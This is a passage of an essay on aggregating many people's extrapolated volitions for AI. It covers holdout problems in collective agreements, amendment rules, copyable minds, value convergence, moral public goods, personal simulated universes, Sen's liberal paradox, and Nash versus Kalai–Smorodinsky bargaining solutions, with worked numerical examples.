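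Getting everyone to sign is harder. Suppose Ana, Ben, Mara and Otto each have an AI representative, and the builders' rules give any disputed resource to whoever used it last, usually Otto. The numbers below are what each person gets in a year. A collective procedure would use the resources better and raise the total from 50 to 68, but all four must agree to change the rules.

| | Ana, Ben and Mara (each) | Otto | Total |
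|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Collective procedure, equal shares | 17 | 17 | 68 |
| Same, with the others each paying Otto 2 | 15 | 23 | 68 |
| The most Otto could demand | 10 | 38 | 68 |

With equal shares, Otto loses 3 and vetoes the change. If the others each pay him 2, all four gain, so they could all agree to leave the individual arrangement. But Otto can refuse that offer too. The others would still gain slightly if he took almost 38, so he has reason to demand far more than his loss. Ana also has a veto, and if she sees Otto being paid for refusing, she may refuse too, even though the change would help her.

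The more patient the parties are, the less the group loses when one of them holds out. In Heitzig's model, the group loses (1 − δ)(*V*\* − *V*) from another round without full agreement, where *V*\* is the total under full agreement, *V* is the present total, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the parties value the next round relative to this one. In the example, the group loses 1.8 if δ is 0.9, but only 0.18 if δ is 0.99. Automated negotiators that answer one another in seconds would push δ towards 1, so the group would lose almost nothing from each refusal.

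Heitzig proves that the parties are certain to reach full agreement if there are only three of them, if they care little enough about the future, or if each party's share of the overall gain outweighs what it could win or lose over how that gain is divided. Nobody knows whether larger and more patient groups might keep forming and dissolving partial agreements at random forever. In an earlier version of the model, with a looser test of which moves are worth making, four parties could cycle in this way. Whichever party held the advantage vetoed a general agreement on the terms then available, and the advantage kept passing from one party to another.

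The model also assumes unlimited side payments, and Heitzig notes that many of the results about reaching agreement don't hold without them. Payments could satisfy Otto if he wants resources, but they may be useless if he thinks a collective procedure would permit something sinful.

### Compromise in the collective start

Otto's veto creates much the same trap that Yudkowsky saw in making compromise a rule for changing rules. Yudkowsky's remedy was to let a strong enough agreement rewrite the whole procedure, which would allow Ana, Ben and Mara to outvote Otto.

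That prevents a single holdout from blocking agreement, but somebody still has to decide how much agreement is required, and any attempt to change that threshold will have to meet it. A majority that can rewrite the rules could also use that power to exclude other people.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) examines groups that use their voting rule to decide whether to replace it. A rule is *self-maintaining* if every proposed replacement loses such a vote. Gafni cites an earlier result by Barbera and Jackson that simple majority is the only stable rule when every rule under consideration treats all voters alike. Without that restriction, Gafni finds a setting in which only dictatorship is self-maintaining.

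An example with three voters shows how this can happen. Suppose Ana, Ben and Mara are each equally likely to support or oppose any future motion, independently of the others. Under simple majority, each gets their way three times in four. Someone then proposes that a "yes" from either Ana or Ben should be enough to pass anything. Ana and Ben would still get their way three times in four, but Mara would get hers only half the time. If Ana and Ben see no reason to object and vote in favour, the new rule passes. Ana can then propose that she alone should decide, and under the new rule her own "yes" is enough to pass it.

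The first step fails if indifferent voters stick with the existing rule, or if Ben foresees what Ana will do next. Gafni considers both possibilities, and also finds that almost any reasonable rule can survive if voters share suitable beliefs about future decisions. But even when indifferent voters favour the existing rule, a weighted voting rule survives every belief that voters might share only if no winning group needs more than two members. In a large population, one or two people could then pass any motion.

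Voters in this model care mainly about getting their own way. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolated people would care about including others, and if they did, they might never start down this path. His collective start therefore avoids the compromise trap only if the people who can rewrite it have good character. It could also create a new trap, because a majority that enjoys deciding for everyone may not vote to switch to an individual procedure. Yudkowsky guessed that the successor system humanity chose might impose a bill of rights on every later system, "even if we change our minds later".

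### Counting people who can be copied

Forum readers credit Wei Dai with the objection that equal standing fails once people can copy their minds. If one person makes a trillion copies of himself and each copy counts as a person, the other eight billion people together hold less than 1% of the weight. The requirement for coherence gives the others little protection. Even if the copies cannot push their own plan through, they can oppose everyone else's, and CEV makes opposition easier than action.

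Yudkowsky's proposal to let the starting population decide whom to admit as an individual does not help here, because the copies would already be part of that population. The builders therefore have to decide how to count people before the collective procedure can correct their mistakes, which is the same weakness he found in an individual starting point.

They could count identical copies as one person. The forum post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a supporting intuition that extra identical copies of someone add little value as long as one survives. The post also notes that this intuition is hard to reconcile with utilitarianism, which values each individual independently and adds up the results. The rule is also easy to evade by giving each copy slightly different experiences before the count.

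Another option is to give minds more weight the more they differ from others, but then a handful of eccentrics could outweigh millions of people who think alike. Using a list of people from before copying was possible would stop the fraud but would exclude children born since. Some copying is also not fraudulent. An engineer might run a million copies of herself for a week to test a million designs and then merge them, and her weight would depend on whether the count fell in that week.

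Separate AI representatives have the same problem whenever influence depends on the number of parties. If three principals share something equally and one splits in two, the two new parties together get half of it instead of a third. Requiring unanimity removes one reason to copy oneself, because a single veto is enough to block a change. Majority rule stops a single party from blocking a change, but it makes copying useful because each copy adds a vote.

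### Amendment rules for several principals

CEV's fifth commitment was to treat the result as a first step that can rewrite itself. For several principals to keep this commitment, they need an amendment procedure that Otto cannot block and that the others cannot use to take everything from him.

The rules could let three-quarters of the principals change any rule, provided they compensate anyone who loses by the change. Ana, Ben and Mara could then adopt the collective procedure by paying Otto 1 each. He would keep his 20 but lose the power to demand 38. This works only for losses that payment can make good. Somebody also has to measure those losses, which gives Otto's representative a reason to exaggerate his. And Otto would go on profiting from the builders' mistake. The principals could let the compensation end after some years, or put an expiry date on the original rules so that Otto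 needed the others' consent to renew them. An expiry date would help only if everyone could tolerate the arrangement that applied when they failed to agree.

Gafni doubts that a separate, stricter rule for amendments offers much protection. Whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers under the ordinary rule can make the stricter one ineffective in practice. The principals would therefore have to prevent ordinary votes from controlling the people or systems that count amendment votes, or their funding.

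They also need a fixed list of members, or someone could reach three-quarters by copying himself. Copies could share the original's place until the existing members voted to admit them separately. Newborn children, however, would get their own places, with guardians to instruct their representatives. This would be unfair to a copy who had become a different person, but that copy could at least ask for admission.

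Even a three-quarters vote should not be able to remove a member from the list. Otherwise the other three could expel Otto and then pass whatever they liked. Yudkowsky would not write even this protection into the starting procedure, because he expected that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. Principals who do not trust one another have more reason to accept the risk of including a mistaken right, since few of them would join a settlement under which they could be expelled.

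## How much must people agree, and can the rest be left to separate domains?

Ana, Ben, Mara and Otto need amendment rules only for questions they have to settle together. CEV's third commitment would keep those questions few, because the AI acts where extrapolated volitions agree and leaves everything else open.

### Pizza toppings and paperclips

In Arbital's example of this commitment, the extrapolation finds that people firmly want to avoid being turned into paperclips by an AI, but that they like many different pizza toppings. An AI acting on this result should stop the paperclip AI and leave the choice of toppings to people. If the extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, Yudkowsky would allow only a few more attempts at defining "volition", because after a dozen attempts, the definition that finally passed would probably just be the first whose remaining flaws nobody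 could see.

People need not agree completely. In Arbital's example, few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objects should be enough to prevent it. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that all human beings, fully extrapolated, are even asking the same moral questions.

Toppings are easy to leave to each person because Ana's choice takes nothing from Ben. Arbital also considers a case of scarcity, where two people ask for juice and the helper can carry only one kind. The helper should bring a kind both like or, otherwise, one that the first person likes and the second doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. But a coin toss still settles a disagreement between the two, and somebody has to choose to use one.

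Suppose Ana wants a valley to stay forest and Ben wants to farm it. If the AI does nothing, Ben can clear the forest and start ploughing. If the AI guards the valley until they agree, Ana keeps her forest for as long as they disagree. Either way, one of them gets what they want while they still disagree, and some of what happens during that time is irreversible.

If Ana and Ben have separate AIs, Ben's may send machines into the valley before Ana's has finished extrapolating her volition. Ana's AI can then accept the farm or stop the ploughs, and either choice decides the matter. A single AI with no rivals could freeze development in every disputed valley. Separate AIs could do this only if they had already agreed on a freeze, on what counts as a dispute, and on who enforces the freeze.

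### Would reflection bring people together?

The number of such disputes depends on how far people's values converge when they reflect. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is an essay on this question from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very advanced AI could go well or badly. The essay collects arguments for and against the view that most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and be moved to pursue it.

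There is some reason to hope for agreement. People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Prevailing opinion on slavery, civil rights and the position of women has moved a long way in one direction, and most undemocratic governments now claim to be democratic. Superintelligent advisers could also correct errors of fact and logic, and let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points.

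MacAskill and Moorhouse think these arguments are weak. People agree about health partly because it helps with almost any goal. Once everyone is healthy, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences will want different things, since the most pleasurable life might be one of constant bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may move far apart as people reflect more.

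People today judge the past by values it gave them, so history will seem to them like progress toward those values. Groups that won better treatment often did so by protesting and striking. Chickens can't do this, and a digital mind designed to enjoy servitude wouldn't want to.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is that we can't count on people to agree about what to do, whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are such facts, the truth is probably so strange that many people would not act on it, or would avoid learning it. If there are none, each person reflects from their own intuitions and by their own standards of a good argument, and nothing guarantees that they reach the same conclusions. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is the best use of a galaxy.

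This is a strong argument against expecting people to agree on the best possible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse set that standard because they think only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. CEV can forbid a disaster with far less agreement. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences disagree about what to do with the galaxies, but both object to turning them into paperclips.

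Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, object to building on convergence at all in *Societal and technological progress* (2025). They describe an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same beliefs and values, and cite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper as an example of work that rests on it. They compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Their own approach to AI safety assumes that disagreement lasts indefinitely.

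In support, Leibo and colleagues cite research on disagreements that do not shrink with education, information or time to think. For example, cultures differ over whether fairness means equal shares or shares according to need, effort or rank. They think courts, legislatures, traffic rules and habits of compromise keep people with such disagreements at peace. They doubt that even preventing human extinction is a neutral goal, since people disagree about how much to sacrifice for it and some cultures put sacred values above survival.

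Part of this criticism does not apply to CEV, which does not depend on people agreeing about everything. Leibo and colleagues recognise that careful versions allow for great uncertainty. Their remaining objection is that CEV gives imaginary, improved people authority over actual ones, and more caution would not answer it. Their evidence is less decisive because it comes from people living ordinary lives, not from anyone who has had centuries to reflect. They also claim more than they need to when they decline to assume convergence on any question, even a factual one, since they still distinguish disputes that better information might settle from clashes of values. The man who reaches for the bleach, for example, has a factual problem, and telling him what is in the glass will probably solve it.

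### Paying jointly for what everyone values a little

People who disagree about most things may still share a few aims, even if each cares about them only slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that such people can gain enormously by funding the shared aims together. A *moral public good* is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that nobody values enough to pay for alone.

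The paper illustrates this with ten billion people who share $100 trillion, so that each has $10,000. They can spend it on three things. *Basics* are goods like food and shelter. *Self-sims* are simulations of the buyer, which nobody else values. *Consensium* is a stand-in for whatever everyone values, perhaps new civilisations of flourishing people. Each costs $1 a unit, and each person's utility is

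*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is what she spends on her own basics, *y* is what she spends on her own self-sims, and *g* is what everyone together spends on consensium.

A dollar of self-sims is worth 0.025 to its buyer, five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium. Someone acting alone therefore buys basics until another dollar of them adds less than 0.025, which happens at $400, and spends the other $9,600 on self-sims. If everyone agrees to contribute equally to consensium, each dollar she gives comes with a dollar from every other person. Together these buy ten billion dollars of consensium, worth 0.05 to her, which is more than she would get from spending her dollar on self-sims, or on basics beyond the first $100.

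| | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | nearly $100tn | $0 |
| Ten billion owners, no agreement | $4tn | $96tn | $0 |
| Ten billion owners who all contribute | $1tn | $0 | $99tn |

By the formula, the agreement raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. It would not be worth making with fewer than five billion people, because spending on self-sims would still give each person more utility. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely, provided people can coordinate.

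People may not manage to fund consensium together. A person who keeps her money while everyone else pays still has her basics and self-sims, and enjoys nearly all the consensium as well, for a utility of about 755. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would prevent this, but one eccentric could block it. A contract that needs 90% of people to sign is harder to block, but each person can reason that her own signature will almost certainly make no difference. A person who sees the contract coming could even change her own values so that she no longer cares about consensium. The organisers would then predict that she will refuse and leave her out, and she would get what her original values favour without paying for it.

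The researchers also describe a way to fund shared goods without enforcement. Someone who thinks that vast numbers of distant agents reason much as she does might treat her own contribution as evidence that they contribute too. This works only for people who accept such evidence as a reason to act. For everyone else, the researchers think the best available answer is a government that can tax, and they warn against a world of millions of independent polities with no way to compel contributions. Giving up the single system has a disadvantage here, because an AI carrying out CEV with control of everyone's resources would not need to collect contributions, and nobody could free-ride on it.

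The result depends on people's preferences. If they spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes whatever the price, as many donors seem to, joint funding changes nothing. If each person's private wants can be fully satisfied, a dictator may spend more on the shared good than ten billion cooperating owners, because only the dictator's private wants have to be met first. People also don't always prefer the largest group. A nationalist who values her nation's benefit a hundred times as much as consensium would rather join a billion compatriots than ten billion human beings. People could also use joint funding for something awful that they all favour, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

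### A universe for each person

People who share no aims could each have a world of their own. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, divides the problem of aligning an AI with many people into extracting each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks combining the values is the hardest step, and probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he proposes to skip it. Superintelligent AI would run a simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to fit that person's extrapolated volition.

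The simulation would be so detailed that its owner could not tell it from ordinary reality, and Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be desirable for them to forget the difference. The other inhabitants would be like characters in a video game, with no experiences of their own. The owner could be a king, a slave or a villain, and could undo actions they regretted. Owners could also visit other people's universes, or share one with someone whose values were close enough, with the option of a "divorce".

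The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy expects that, given a reasonable way of combining people's values, each person would do at least as well as they would in a private utopia, as isolated from others as they wish. Groups that agreed on a utopia could live in it together. She considers this outcome easy to imagine and far better than an AI turning the world into paperclips, but does not claim it is the best possible.

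Either version would suit a world of many AIs. To run its principal's domain, each AI would need only that principal's extrapolated volition, and it would not have to look for coherence with other principals' volitions within that domain.

### What the walls leave unsettled

Suppose Otto wants to rule over servants who suffer. In Yampolskiy's design, the simulated servants feel nothing. But nobody knows how to check whether a convincing simulated person has experiences, and Otto may care whether his servants do. If his extrapolated volition is for servants who really suffer, the AI must either deceive him or create servants who do.

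Kosoy would require Otto to get consent before simulating anyone who already existed. She concedes that he could still create new low-status people to lord over, and that this could be bad. This rule is also hard to enforce. Another participant in the discussion points out that an experience Otto asks for might contain a detailed simulation of his enemy suffering.

The servants have no AI representatives, because Kosoy counts only people who are alive when the AI starts. Anyone who wants to protect them must get the other principals to agree on a rule and to let somebody inspect Otto's domain. CEV makes this sort of prohibition easy, since many people would object strongly. But Otto gains a great deal from his servants, whereas Arbital's prediction that objectors would win on animal welfare was based on hardly anyone gaining much from hurting animals.

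The others could instead pay Otto to treat the digital minds well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a minority who care about digital minds could buy better treatment for them where the majority would give up little by agreeing. But if people can be paid to give up cruelty, others have a reason to threaten it. They warn that on many moral views, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. Under an enforced ban, Otto at least couldn't charge others for refraining from cruelty.

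Mara cares what happens in Otto's domain. Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values served less well, and he worries that such people might sabotage the system. That exception is too narrow. Mara wishes Otto no harm, but a perfect universe of her own won't satisfy her while his servants suffer. Ana may want the company of her actual brother, who would rather live alone, and people who enjoy competing for status need real rivals.

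Kosoy thinks most people care little about what happens far away from them. She would rather tolerate distant things she disapproves of than let other people control her life. Her example is a majority who are disgusted by gay sex and want it to happen nowhere. This is a good reason to protect each person's domain from other people's disgust. But extrapolation could make people care more about distant events. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rich people to spend most of their wealth on whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, and those may include wants about the universe at large. Separate domains would then satisfy people less as reflection made them more concerned for others.

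Leibo and colleagues expect communities' norms to affect outsiders in any case. For example, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups seek laws that bind industries with other priorities. Leibo and colleagues would leave the communities in contact and have many overlapping authorities, from individual users to regulators, handle such conflicts. This would leave people with more to disagree about, but it wouldn't require anyone to live in a simulation.

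Somebody also has to decide how much matter and energy each domain gets, and Yampolskiy lists this among the unsolved problems. The difficulty depends on what people want. If Mara can get nearly everything she wants within the Milky Way, and Otto wants as many galaxies as possible, she can take the Milky Way and he can take the rest. If Ben and Otto both want as many galaxies as possible, for incompatible purposes, an equal split leaves each with half of what he could have had. Separate domains work best for people who are easily satisfied, and those people would also find it easiest to compromise.

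Children born inside a domain complicate the division. If each child's share comes from the parents' domain, children in large families get small shares. If it comes from everybody's domains, large families gain while other people's domains shrink.

The computers running these worlds also need protection. Yampolskiy quotes the writer Faggella, who imagines a singleton that rules the physical world and keeps the computers safe while people live in virtual worlds. That would bring back the single system that CEV assumed, with a narrower job. Several AIs could share the job under a treaty, but they would first have to agree on cruelty, inspection and shares.

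### The Prude, the Lewd and the book

Suppose the principals do agree on all of that, and each of them has the final say over their own affairs. They can still end up with one outcome when all of them would prefer another. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He begins with the example that if you prefer pink walls to white ones, society should let you have them, even if most people would like to see your walls white.

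Sen asked whether a method of ranking outcomes for society could meet three conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain:* it works whatever rankings the individuals have.
- *Pareto principle:* if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
- *Minimal liberty:* at least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes, differing only in some personal matter, which society ranks as that person does.

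He proved that no method can meet all three and always leave society with a best outcome. His example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Call the outcomes *a*, in which the Prude reads it, *b*, in which the Lewd reads it, and *c*, in which nobody does. Econlib sets out how they rank them:

- The Prude prefers *c* to *a* and *a* to *b*. He would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the Lewd have it.
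- The Lewd prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. He would enjoy the book, but would enjoy the Prude's having to read it even more.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Outcomes *a* and *c* differ only in whether the Prude reads. That is his affair, so society ranks *c* above *a*.
2. Outcomes *b* and *c* differ only in whether the Lewd reads. That is his affair, so society ranks *b* above *c*.
3. Both men prefer *a* to *b*, so society ranks *a* above *b*.

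Society therefore prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. Whichever outcome it chooses, one of the conditions requires it to rank another outcome higher.

The same trouble can arise without a single shared copy of the book. Suppose the first person has the final say between *w* and *x*, and the second between *y* and *z*, where all four outcomes are different. From best to worst, the first person ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, and the second ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. Society must put *w* above *x* and *y* above *z*, because those are personal matters. It must also put *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*, because both people do, and this completes another circle. If the two people have the final say over the same pair, any disagreement about it produces a contradiction.

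Arbital discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One of its suggestions is to give her the topping she would pick if offered all three. The Prude and the Lewd, if offered all their options at once, would pick different ones from each other.

The circle arises only if each man cares more about whether the other reads the book than about whether he reads it himself. If the Prude disapproved of the Lewd's reading it but hated reading it himself even more, the two men would not both prefer *a* to *b*, and society could settle on *b*. The followers of two missionary faiths might fit the pattern after extrapolation, since each group might accept a lapse of its own if the other gave up a practice that the first abhorred.

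Extrapolation might also remove the conflict. If the Prude knew more, he might find the book harmless, and if he were more the person he wished to be, he might not want to control what others read. But Mara's concern for Otto's servants also involves another principal's domain, and reflection might strengthen it. An AI could avoid the circle by ignoring every wish about other people's affairs, or by letting each person veto wishes that concern them, but either rule could exclude Mara's wish as well as the Prude's.

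A contract is the obvious alternative. Suppose each man has his own copy of the book. The Prude loses 1 if he reads it himself and 2 if the Lewd reads it. The Lewd gains 1 if he reads it himself and 2 if the Prude reads it. Each cell lists the Prude's total first.

| | The Lewd reads | The Lewd does not |
|---|---|---|
| The Prude reads | −3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| The Prude does not | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If each man decides for himself, the Prude doesn't read and the Lewd does, so the Prude's payoff is −2 and the Lewd's is 1. If they sign a contract under which the Prude reads and the Lewd abstains, their payoffs rise to −1 and 2. AI representatives could find such deals with little effort, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break. The contract doesn't override either man's rights, since each gave up his own choice freely.

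The theorem still holds, because the contract relies on a different idea of a right. Sen's condition fixes how society ranks the two outcomes, whereas a tradable right gives its holder control over what happens. Replying to two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, Sen observed that they accepted his proof and disputed only his definition of liberalism. Relaxing his assumptions in other ways does not always remove the conflict between rights and the Pareto principle. Zamora Bonilla reports a 2019 proof by Chung that the conflict can still arise when people describe the world differently, as separately extrapolated principals might.

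Both men would be tempted to break the agreement. The Prude gains 1 by only pretending to read, and the Lewd gains 1 by reading in secret. Somebody would have to watch them both in private, which separate domains were supposed to prevent. Either man might also refuse to sign. The Prude could think it degrading to give up his own virtue to protect the Lewd's, and they would then be left with an outcome that both consider worse.

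The free-rider problem returns when more people are involved. If ten billion people each object slightly to something Otto does, and together could easily afford to pay him to stop, each would rather the others paid. Otto would also have a reason to take up whatever habit offended the most people, so that they would pay him to stop.

Even two honest parties have to agree on a price. If the Prude and the Lewd can also pay each other, either could hold out for almost all of the other's gain, just as Otto could hold out over the collective procedure.

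## How would separately extrapolated volitions bargain?

The Prude and the Lewd could both gain from a contract, but their rights did not fix its price. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies rules for fixing it. If several AI systems have extrapolated their principals' volitions separately, such a rule could replace CEV's search for coherence. The procedure would have four steps:

1. *Extrapolate each principal*, without yet combining anything.
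2. *Represent each result as utilities.* A utility is a number attached to an outcome, and it is higher the more the principal's extrapolated self prefers that outcome.
3. *Fix the feasible outcomes and the disagreement point.* The feasible outcomes are those the parties could bring about together. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement.
4. *Apply a bargaining solution*, a rule that picks one of the feasible outcomes.

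### Turning a volition into numbers

The utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose Ana's extrapolated self likes forest best, then pasture, then desert. An AI can assign forest a utility of 1 and desert a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between getting pasture for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of forest and a 30% chance of desert, then pasture gets 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions has utilities of this kind.

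Ana's choices do not determine where her scale starts or how large its units are. Setting desert at 20, pasture at 27 and forest at 30 would fit her choices equally well. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ in starting point and unit size, but we can convert between them because both measure temperature, and there is no similar link between Ana's scale and Ben's. She may prefer forest to desert far more intensely than he does, or far less, and their choices between gambles would be the same either way.

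*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) describes a two-person bargaining problem as a set of points on a plane, one of which marks the status quo. Each point gives the two parties' utilities from a feasible agreement. The set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, because the parties could also agree to choose between any two feasible agreements by lottery.

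### Two bargaining solutions

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the two parties' utilities from an agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point. Among the agreements that leave neither party below the disagreement point, the Nash solution is the one with the largest product of gains:

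(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 units of a resource to divide, and each values only their own units, at 1 per unit. If they both get nothing when they fail to agree, the disagreement point is (0, 0). Giving Ana *x* units makes the product of their gains *x*(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 5, so they get 5 each. If Ana would instead get 4 units and Ben none when they fail to agree, the product is (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 7. Ana then gets 7 and Ben gets 3, which is the same as Ana keeping her 4 and the two of them splitting the other 6 equally.

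Nash did not start from the product. He started from four conditions and proved that only this rule meets them all:

- *Efficiency:* no feasible outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- *Symmetry:* if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
- *Independence of scale:* moving the zero of a party's utilities, or changing the size of the units, does not change which outcome the rule picks.
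- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* if some outcomes become impossible, but the one the rule picked is still available, the rule still picks it.

Roth shows that the efficiency condition can be replaced by the seemingly weaker condition that each party must gain from the agreement. AI representatives that accept the other three conditions and insist only on some gain for their own principals will therefore reach an efficient agreement.

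Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, chose a different set of four conditions and arrived at a different rule. Let *b*₁ be the most the first party could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point, and *b*₂ the same for the second party. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best feasible outcome at which

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*b*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*b*₂ − *d*₂)

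Each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the 10-unit example, this gives the same answers as the Nash solution. Starting from (0, 0), each party gains 5 of a possible 10, and starting from (4, 0), each gains 3 of a possible 6.

As Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, the two solutions share symmetry, independence of scale and at least a weak form of efficiency. Adding independence of irrelevant alternatives to these properties leaves only the Nash solution, while adding *monotonicity* instead leaves only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Monotonicity requires that if Ana's best possible result stays the same and, for every utility Ana might get, the most Ben can get does not fall, Ben must not end up with less.

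The Nash solution can violate monotonicity. Suppose Ana's favourite plan gives the pair utilities of (10, 0), Ben's favourite gives (0, 10), and a compromise gives (7.5, 7.5). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both pick the compromise. Then somebody discovers a plan that gives (10, 7). Its product of utilities is 70, against 56.25 for the compromise, so the Nash solution switches to it, and Ben drops from 7.5 to 7 even though his options improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes a lottery with about a 77% chance of the new plan and a 23% chance of Ben's favourite, which gives each of them an expected utility of about 7.7.

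A principal could reasonably prefer either rule. Ben would find it hard to accept ending up worse off because of a discovery that gave him better options. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes each principal's share depend on extreme outcomes that nobody expects, and a principal could gain by arguing about what those extremes are.

### Adding utilities instead

An alternative to both is to choose the outcome with the largest total utility. In the 10-unit example, every division totals 10, so the sum does not favour any of them. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten, her choices stay the same, because only the units of her scale have changed. The Nash product becomes ten times larger for every division, so an equal split is still best. But the total is now 10*x* + (10 − *x*), which is largest when Ana gets everything.

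The table also includes two changes to what Ben wants. In one, he has no use for more than 8 units. In the other, he dislikes gambles, and his utility is the square root of the number of units he gets. Each cell gives Ana's units first, and the disagreement point is (0, 0) except in the second row.

| | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | any division |
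| Disagreement point (4, 0) | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | any division |
| Ana's utilities multiplied by ten | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| Ben cannot use more than 8 | 5, 5 | 5.6, 4.4 | any that gives Ben 8 or fewer |
| Ben dislikes gambles | 6.7, 3.3 | 6.2, 3.8 | 9.75, 0.25 |

Someone who prefers the sum could first put everyone on a common scale, with 0 for each person's worst outcome and 1 for their best. This has odd results, because the choice of scale determines who gets more. If Ben can use only 8 units, each one moves him an eighth of the way to his best outcome, while a unit moves Ana only a tenth of the way. The largest total then gives Ben 8 units and Ana 2. If Ben could use 12 units, and the scale ran up to that outcome even though only 10 units exist, each unit would move him only a twelfth of the way, and Ana would get all 10.

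Bargaining solutions avoid this choice by ignoring intensity, which is sometimes a serious fault. The factor of ten might be real. If Ana is starving and Ben wants the units for a hobby, most people would give Ana more than half, but both bargaining solutions would divide the units equally if Ana and Ben had the same attitude to gambles. Ana would probably get even less than that, because a starving person is likely to be very cautious about losing the first few units, and the last row of the table shows that caution reduces a person's share.

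In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) gets the same effect from a model of haggling. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that talks break down. Two similar players split the surplus equally, but if one is more risk-averse, that player gets less. The equal split extends to *n* players, who get 1/*n* each. Nash's conditions also extend to larger groups, where the rule is to maximise the product of everyone's gains. But Rasmusen notes that there is no standard model of how more than two self-interested parties would bargain. The Nash solution is therefore better supported as a rule that many principals could adopt than as a prediction of what their AIs would agree on if left to bargain by themselves.

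Adding and bargaining can also lead to different choices for a single person. Wei Dai (2010), in *Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario*, imagines an egoist who is unsure how much she values resources. She is 99% confident that their value to her grows with the logarithm of the amount, and gives a 1% chance to the square root, which grows far faster. She can work either on a project that makes a singleton very slightly more likely, or on one that makes her a million times richer if there is no singleton. Under a singleton, her prospects would be as good as a one-in-five-billion chance of owning the universe. If she adds the two valuations, weighted by her confidence in each, the square-root value of a whole universe is so large that it determines the result despite its 1% weight, and she should work towards the singleton. If the two sets of values bargain instead, with power in proportion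 to her confidence in them, the logarithmic values have 99 times as much power and she should pursue the money.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed the negotiation method with Nick Bostrom, evidently wrote a reply saying that the two of them would simply add in a case like this. They wanted bargaining for cases where adding is ill-defined, such as weighing the happiness a utilitarian values against the broken promise a Kantian objects to. Ord thought bargaining would get hard cases mostly right where other methods give no answer, though he did not think it a plausible candidate for the one correct answer. This argument supports bargaining between Ana and Ben better than it supports bargaining inside one mind, because one person can at least try to put her own doubts on a single scale.

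### Where coherence is silent

CEV's coherence rule gives a fourth answer to the 10-unit example. Ana's extrapolated volition is to have all 10 units herself, and Ben's is to have them all himself. They may agree that nobody should destroy the units, but they do not agree on any division. Yudkowsky's AI would therefore leave the division undecided and do nothing.

A bargaining solution always returns an outcome, although this is just the disagreement point when no agreement would help both parties. It also doesn't require an exchange rate between Ana's utilities and Ben's. But the outcome depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Moving the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (4, 0) transferred 2 units from Ben to Ana, although their preferences had not changed.

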